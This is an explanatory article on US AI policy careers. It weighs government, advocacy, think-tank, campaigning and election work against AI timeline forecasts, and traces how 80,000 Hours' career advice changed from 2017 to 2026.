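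| Size and durability | Large for a few people; rules last until a successor changes them | Small unless officials use it; expertise lasts | Usually small, but a law can last decades | Occasionally large; attention fades | Large in a close race; at least one term |
| Freedom to speak | Low | Fairly high | Moderate | High | Low |
| Dependence on who holds power | High | Moderate | High | Lower | Very high |
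| Main risk of harm | Bad rules that are hard to reverse | Bad advice | A flawed law | A backlash | Tying AI safety to one party |
| If AI comes late | Influence can grow greatly | Expertise can lead to a senior post | Contacts grow if the group survives | A movement has time to grow | There are more elections to influence |

The best argument for inside work is that ideas need someone with the authority to adopt them and the patience to make them work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two laws on the opioid epidemic that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018. They mainly dealt with prescriptions, but the crisis had shifted to illegal fentanyl, and deaths kept rising through 2022. An AI law could become outdated in the same way, and although an advocate could point this out, only officials could rewrite the rules.

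People outside government can act faster and argue for unpopular policies. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute could publicly criticise the gap in SB 53's rules on stolen models, whereas officials have to support their superiors' policies. Lobbyists have less freedom than campaigners because they need politicians to keep meeting them. A former CAIP employee thinks its closure left no advocacy group that focuses entirely on catastrophic AI risk and describes it in those terms.

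The midterms have just passed, so someone who starts election work in January 2027 will wait almost two years for the next general election for Congress, and the winners won't take office until January 2029. State races and special elections come sooner. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, transformative AI is most likely to arrive during the next president's term, so helping to choose that president could matter a great deal, but only if AI doesn't arrive first.

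People inside and outside government can both do harm. 80,000 Hours thinks officials run a higher risk because a bad government policy is harder to reverse than a mistaken think-tank report. Officials may also give the impression that the government is managing a danger when it isn't, which is a concern with disclosure laws that don't require audits. But outside advocates share responsibility for the laws they help pass. A former CAIP employee says Congress has historically fully repealed fewer than one law per two-year term, and suggests automatic expiry dates as a safeguard.

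Advocates can also provoke a backlash by working with officials. A commenter on Green-Lowe's post argued that working with the Biden administration had created lasting Republican opposition to AI safety. Green-Lowe thought Republicans were mainly hostile to regulation and to Biden, and advised supporting bills with sponsors from both parties. President Trump's September 2026 agreement with AI companies suggests that the opposition was less lasting than the commenter feared.

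### Why people move between them

Government staff and outside advocates need each other. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer who handles several issues has only 20–30 minutes a year to think about AI. Such a staffer needs someone outside to explain the problem and supply a draft, and the outsider needs someone inside to put it into a bill. Several offices invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for defence and spending bills, and it submitted 15 proposals.

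People move between government and outside organisations when their job stops being useful or they lose it after an election. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy asked in early 2025 whether to leave. The adviser thought staying could be worthwhile, since the government had few people with that knowledge and might soon have fewer. But she also suggested organisations outside government, including the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53 later that year. She warned that other departing officials might be competing for the same jobs.

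The earlier comparison assumed that nobody changes jobs. Suppose the 24-year-old spends 2027 and 2028 at Commerce with an influence of 1, then becomes an advocate. Counting only importance, those two years are worthwhile if they raise the person's influence as an advocate by at least 13%, from 4 to 4.53. With leverage included, the increase has to be about 59%. Knowing how officials write export rules could easily make an advocate 13% more effective, but 59% is a lot to expect from two years in a junior job.

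The payoff from moving from advocacy into government depends on the level of entry. Suppose the 24-year-old works as an advocate until 2029, then joins Commerce at the level the analyst would have reached by then, with the same one in ten chance of a senior post. The payoff is 4.14 on importance alone and 3.73 with leverage. This beats starting at Commerce on both measures, but staying in advocacy is slightly better when leverage is included. If the advocate has to start at the bottom at Commerce, the payoff falls to 3.49 on importance alone and 3.11 with leverage, even if the chance of promotion stays the same.

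Advocacy can make it harder to enter government later if it ties a person to one party. Someone who plans to make that move is probably safer at a think tank or a group that works with both parties.

### Who should choose which

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028, lobbying is the best choice for most newcomers who can start immediately at a group with access to legislators. Public campaigning is better for good organisers or speakers who want something politicians aren't yet willing to support. Officials who already work on AI should usually stay, because nobody could replace their knowledge in time. Think-tank research is the best choice only for experts whose advice officials already want. Election work is the worst choice on this timeline, except for people who can influence politicians by threatening to spend money against them.

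If transformative AI arrives between 2029 and 2036, government work becomes much more attractive to people who can get a congressional job or draft rules at an agency. Election work is the strongest option for people with political experience who expect transformative AI during the next presidential term. A technical specialist might do best to start at a think tank and then move to a more senior government post. Lobbying still suits a good advocate whose group has reliable funding.

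If transformative AI arrives after 2036, working up through government is best for people with unusually good chances of promotion. Others may do more by building an organisation, a public movement or a body of research that officials can use later. Longer timelines don't necessarily favour the civil service for an ordinary entrant, since most people who start there never reach a senior post.

For the 24-year-old, the choice still depends on whether the Commerce job involves drafting chip rules. Before accepting the advocacy job, they should ask how many months of funding the group has and which offices have used its work.

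## How career advisers changed their recommendations

A career adviser would probably have encouraged the 24-year-old to take the Commerce job in 2017 and would probably discourage it today. Forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner than they did in 2017, which explains some of the change. But the warning against starting at the bottom of the civil service had appeared by 2023, and it had little to do with forecasts then.

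### Learning first and pushing for policies later

In June 2017, 80,000 Hours published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which gave early advice on these careers. Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, advised people who wanted to put policies into practice to build career capital and gradually aim for higher posts in the executive branch or Congress. He reasoned that senior people would be better placed to determine policy as AI matured. Nobody yet knew which office would matter most, so he also advised readers to take opportunities as they arose.

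Brundage assumed there would probably be time for this. He described a common view that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term, although he couldn't rule out surprisingly sudden advances. For the moment, he thought research was probably worth more than advocacy, because there were few good proposals to advocate.

A forum post that September, by someone who recruited researchers for the same institute, went further. The recruiter thought it was too early to propose most concrete policies, since nobody knew, for example, whether a national AI laboratory would help or do harm, and a bad law is hard to reverse. Most people, however talented, couldn't contribute directly yet. They should study, get into influential positions and be ready to act at short notice once researchers had worked out what to ask for. (The recruiter has since marked the post as no longer endorsed.)

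Under those assumptions, people lost little by advancing slowly, because a senior official in 2018 would not have known which AI policies to support. Advisers kept this view for several years. A career review from about 2021 advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research instead of pushing for a specific proposal. It said AI might transform society within a few decades.

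### The case for hundreds of Americans

80,000 Hours argued in 2019 that there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in jobs that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. It reasoned that the US government was likely to be a key actor and would do better with more thoughtful people who understood AI. This argument didn't depend on transformative AI being close. The organisation also hired a specialist, Niel Bowerman, to help Americans enter the field.

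When 80,000 Hours revised the article in July 2023, it dropped the words "one day" and changed "a chance" that the career would have little social impact to "a significant chance". Since the previous version, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and politicians had begun to promise action on AI. 80,000 Hours now thought newcomers might benefit from experience directly related to AI, because interest in the subject had grown. But a footnote still gave a median estimate of 122 years until AI automates all jobs, so 80,000 Hours seems to have been responding more to politics than to forecasts.

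The 2023 version already contained the advice that counts most against the Commerce offer. 80,000 Hours generally didn't recommend entry-level jobs in the executive branch, because it is very hard to rise through the bureaucracy from there. It suggested getting a law degree or a relevant master's first, to start at a higher level. It also preferred jobs in Congress to graduate-entry federal jobs, because it thought staffers would learn more and make better contacts. These reasons would apply even if transformative AI were 50 years away.

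Government officials had given 80,000 Hours an idea for a faster route. A newcomer would find someone who is rising quickly and could become the most senior official in their field, win that person's trust and become indispensable to them. The officials thought this could lead to a large impact sooner than almost any other approach, especially for someone lucky in their choice of mentor. An analyst at Commerce could try it from an entry-level job, so the 24-year-old should find out who their boss would be.

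80,000 Hours also recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, so neither of the 24-year-old's offers was its first choice. It thought the companies would affect AI more in the near term and that people could move from them into government fairly easily.

In a review of AI governance careers published the same year, 80,000 Hours was less discouraging about low-level jobs. It described a "standard government track", in which people start at a relatively low level and work their way up, and didn't advise against it. Other people specialise in AI and move in and out of government, which can make it harder to become senior. Others take a government job because they see a chance to have an impact immediately, but 80,000 Hours didn't generally recommend planning a career around that.

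In 2023, 80,000 Hours discouraged people early in their careers from trying to have an impact right away, because it thought they should first build skills, contacts and credentials to use when an opportunity came. Anyone who expects the most important decisions in 2027 and 2028 would now have to consider the approach it discouraged.

### When forecasts began to shape the advice

In February 2025, a federal employee asked 80,000 Hours whether to leave government. The employee wasn't in a leadership position, doubted they were achieving much, and was considering a move to the Department of Agriculture. The adviser argued against that move and thought staying could be worthwhile, because the government had few staff who understood AI.

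She also expected the government to become gradually more stable. That was too optimistic, at least for senior staff, since the number of career senior executives fell by 28% between the end of the Biden administration and January 2026. But her main argument may have become stronger, because the departures left fewer specialists.

In the same column, the adviser answered a student who feared that AI would automate virtually all jobs within three years. She told the student to finish the degree and get decent grades, but not to collect credentials for their own sake. AI progress could still stall, she noted, and the student would then need to be employable.

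Later in 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled. It suggested that others ask whether their plans fitted their AGI timelines and whether they should aim to have an impact sooner.

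The public debate was mostly about other causes. One commenter feared that people who wanted to work on nuclear weapons or animal welfare would lose a trusted source of advice, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. A member of staff replied that the website didn't reflect how urgent they believed AI had become. Nobody in that exchange asked how long it takes to become influential in government, although that question matters more if transformative AI will arrive sooner.

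By November, *The US AI policy landscape* had turned the new forecasts into specific career advice. 80,000 Hours still prioritized career capital, even if that meant an early job unrelated to AI. But it advised people who expected the most important decisions within 3–5 years to work on AI sooner. It said they should probably choose shorter or part-time master's degrees over long law degrees or PhDs, apply for fellowships such as Horizon's, and consider jobs in Congress. It thought a strong performer in Congress might go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

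This partly reversed 80,000 Hours' 2023 advice, which put a law degree from Yale or Harvard first on its list of recommended postgraduate courses. A reader who followed that advice would probably have applied in autumn 2023, started in 2024 and expected to finish in 2027. They would have been in their second year when 80,000 Hours began steering people with short timelines away from such degrees. Finishing might still make sense, because the first year's cost was already sunk and a law degree still opens many government jobs.

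80,000 Hours was more negative about PhDs. It thought they usually weren't worth the time for people who want policy careers, because they can take more than six years and help little outside academia and a few technical fields. It made exceptions for people who have already started one, people studying in Britain, where PhDs are shorter, and people aiming for particular jobs that value the degree. It also thought, without giving data, that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy, which would favour applying for jobs sooner.

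Even with a 3–5 year horizon, it considered some investment in career capital worthwhile, except for people who were highly confident of very short timelines, such as those who thought AGI was fairly likely by 2027. That exception probably applied to few readers in November 2025. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so the exception might now apply to someone who trusts their forecast.

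80,000 Hours repeated much of this in a February 2026 newsletter post headed "Many AI policy careers won't matter". It didn't estimate how many wouldn't, and its advice was less alarming than the title. It still told newcomers to expect that most entry-level policy jobs wouldn't focus on AI, and to value those jobs for what they teach. The advice differed mainly in emphasis, as 80,000 Hours now advised everyone to avoid long prerequisites such as PhDs.

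In its current career review, written before the November 2026 midterms, 80,000 Hours still advises against starting in a low-level civil service job. The advice has hardly changed since 2023, but short AI timelines make it more urgent, and 80,000 Hours now bases it on how long it takes to move up as well as how hard it is to get promoted.

The same review also says that people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to experts. Both statements can be true if a junior job gives access to those decision makers. 80,000 Hours lists the bureau that administers chip export controls among the offices most likely to matter for AI, so its general advice counts less against a job drafting chip rules there than against a typical entry-level job.

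### Todd's three scenarios

Benjamin Todd gave a more flexible answer when Qureshi interviewed him on 7 May 2026. He had talked to forecasters in the San Francisco Bay Area that February and was shocked that many of those with the best records put a 10% chance on automated AI research within the year. In the transcript from 80,000 Hours, he describes three scenarios for planning a career:

| Scenario | What happens | What it favours |
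|---|---|---|
| Short | AI research is automated within a couple of years, and AGI follows in 2028–30 | Using the skills and position a person already has |
| Medium | Bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s | A few years of building career capital, especially for young people |
| Long | Current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for decades | More career capital and more time to try different options |

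Todd sees a good argument for acting as if the short scenario is true. The world would be least prepared in that scenario, so each person's work might matter more, and someone who guessed wrong could usually change plans later. But a student who has just started university may not graduate before AGI arrives in the short scenario, and most people could do more in the medium one.

He concluded that people should generally plan for a date somewhat later than the short scenario. A young person should usually give more weight to the medium scenario, while someone already established can concentrate on the short one because their influence has less room to grow. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he also encourages people to ask when their own impact will peak instead of exactly when AGI will arrive.

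Todd described the best year as the point where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. Comparing growth rates is more precise. If leverage falls by 20% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while a person's influence grows by more than 25% a year (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A graduate whose influence doubles every two years (about 41% a year) should keep building it. An official whose influence grows by 5% a year would do better to use it immediately.

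Todd's estimates show how much this depends on promotion. He guessed that an influential official can help 10 to 100 times as much as a new graduate, but that range doesn't account for work losing value over time. In 2023 he estimated that a year of work loses two-thirds to nine-tenths of its value over a decade. If both estimates are right, a year of work by someone who has become influential after a decade would be worth 1 to 33 times as much as a year at the start of their career. If only one entrant in ten becomes influential and the others stay at a newcomer's level, the later year would be worth 0.2 to 3.6 times as much on average.

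Those ranges don't yet include the chance that AI arrives first. Todd's advice to aim at the medium scenario is therefore much safer for someone whose career is already advancing than for a typical new civil servant. For the 24-year-old, the advice could equally mean spending a few years at the advocacy group becoming known for expertise in one subject.

He also told Qureshi that people can move into AI work within months. He recommended that they take a short course, choose a broad kind of work, talk to people at organisations they might join and, if they have time, produce a piece of work to show employers. This three-month plan is much faster than Brundage's gradual path, but it is a way to get a first job in policy. Someone who follows it may still need years to become senior.

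### Who still defends long paths

Ord gives the clearest defence of slow investments, including rising through government, because he thinks nobody should plan around a single arrival date. 80,000 Hours had announced a strategy built around AGI by 2030, but it still brought his long argument against relying too heavily on such dates to a large audience. It published an interview that Wiblin recorded with him in July 2026 about 14 mistakes people make with timelines.

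80,000 Hours hasn't abandoned long paths either. In its current review, it calls policy master's degrees particularly useful in Washington and says that senior roles often require or strongly prefer an advanced degree. It also sends readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The site's more than 100 guides cover topics from graduate school and internships to security clearances and jobs in particular institutions. Much of that information is useful on any timeline, because even someone who expects AGI in 2028 needs to know how federal hiring works.

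### Did the advice follow evidence about careers?

Most of the recent changes followed forecasts or political events. The table lists the most likely cause of each, based on the reasons advisers gave at the time.

| Recommendation | When it appeared | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid entry-level jobs in the executive branch | By July 2023 | Promotion is difficult from that level |
| Get experience related to AI | July 2023 | Growing public and political interest |
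| Consider an earlier payoff | 2025 | AGI by 2030 seemed plausible |
| Prefer shorter degrees if decisions are 3–5 years away | November 2025 | Forecasts |
| Avoid PhDs | November 2025 | They take too long and often add little in policy |
| Consider state government | More prominent from November 2025 | States were passing AI laws |

The advice on state government is the best example of advisers learning from events. In 2017 Brundage saw state jobs mostly as a way to gain experience, except in prominent states such as California. By November 2025, California had passed the AI law SB 53, and 80,000 Hours treated state governments as one of five main places to influence AI policy.

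Forecasts are a legitimate reason to change career advice. If transformative AI will probably arrive in 2030, a degree that ends in 2033 is a worse choice, even without new evidence about universities. But forecasts can reverse quickly, as they did in 2025 and again in 2026. Advice that depends on the reader's own forecast, such as "if you expect the key decisions within 3–5 years", remains useful through such changes better than a recommendation for everyone.

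Advisers need evidence about careers, not just a forecast, to tell which route is fastest, and their evidence has improved little since 2019. The original article relied on interviews and rough promotion models, and 80,000 Hours admitted that it hadn't checked officials' stories or collected data on who gets promoted. In *The US AI policy landscape*, it recommended Horizon and TechCongress as quick ways into government but gave no figures on what their fellows did next, although TechCongress had published some by then.

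Better evidence wouldn't necessarily have changed the advice. GAO's finding that people joined the career Senior Executive Service at about 50 strongly supports the warning against starting at a low level in the civil service. But it would also have been useful in 2017, when Brundage recommended a gradual climb and the main open question was how long that climb would take.

Todd told Qureshi that people who took 80,000 Hours' advice to work on AI around 2015 or 2016 are now often very senior in nonprofits, safety teams or governments. This is encouraging evidence that ten years can be long enough to build such a career. However, he didn't say how many people followed the advice, how many of them chose government, or what happened to the rest. 80,000 Hours has advised many people individually, so it could ask those it advised in 2019 which jobs they took and how senior they have become.

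### What advisers and funders stand to gain

The organisations that give this advice often have links to the jobs they recommend. In its 2023 revision, 80,000 Hours disclosed that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was its largest funder. The article also listed Open Philanthropy as a place to work and recommended Horizon and CSET. Open Philanthropy had paid for the first class of Horizon fellows and nearly all of CSET's early work.

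Some people who helped with the article also had a stake in the subject. 80,000 Hours thanked Remco Zwetsloot, who later founded Horizon, and Ben Buchanan, who later worked on AI at the White House. Their experience made them worth consulting, but people who have chosen a career or recruit for it may overrate it.

Such links probably make advisers too optimistic about AI policy as a whole, because a funder that wants more people in the field has little reason to pay for advice to avoid it. The links give advisers less reason to favor fast routes over slow ones. Horizon has a more specific interest, because it fills fellowships as well as running a career website. Its enthusiasm for fellowships therefore warrants more caution than its explanation of how a congressional committee works.

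80,000 Hours also had an incentive to sound urgent once it had committed to AI, and Todd's May interview came out the same week as his book. Yet he argued in the interview that most people shouldn't act as if only the next three years matter. There is no public evidence that a funder dictated the advice.

In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, Brundage helpfully lists his past work at OpenAI, universities and the Department of Energy, and warns that it probably biases him.

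The 24-year-old could also ask people who have no stake in recruiting for AI policy. Former analysts in the Commerce Department's chip-control office would know how soon newcomers there draft rules and how many have been promoted. Former staff of the advocacy group could say how often a senator's office used a junior colleague's work.
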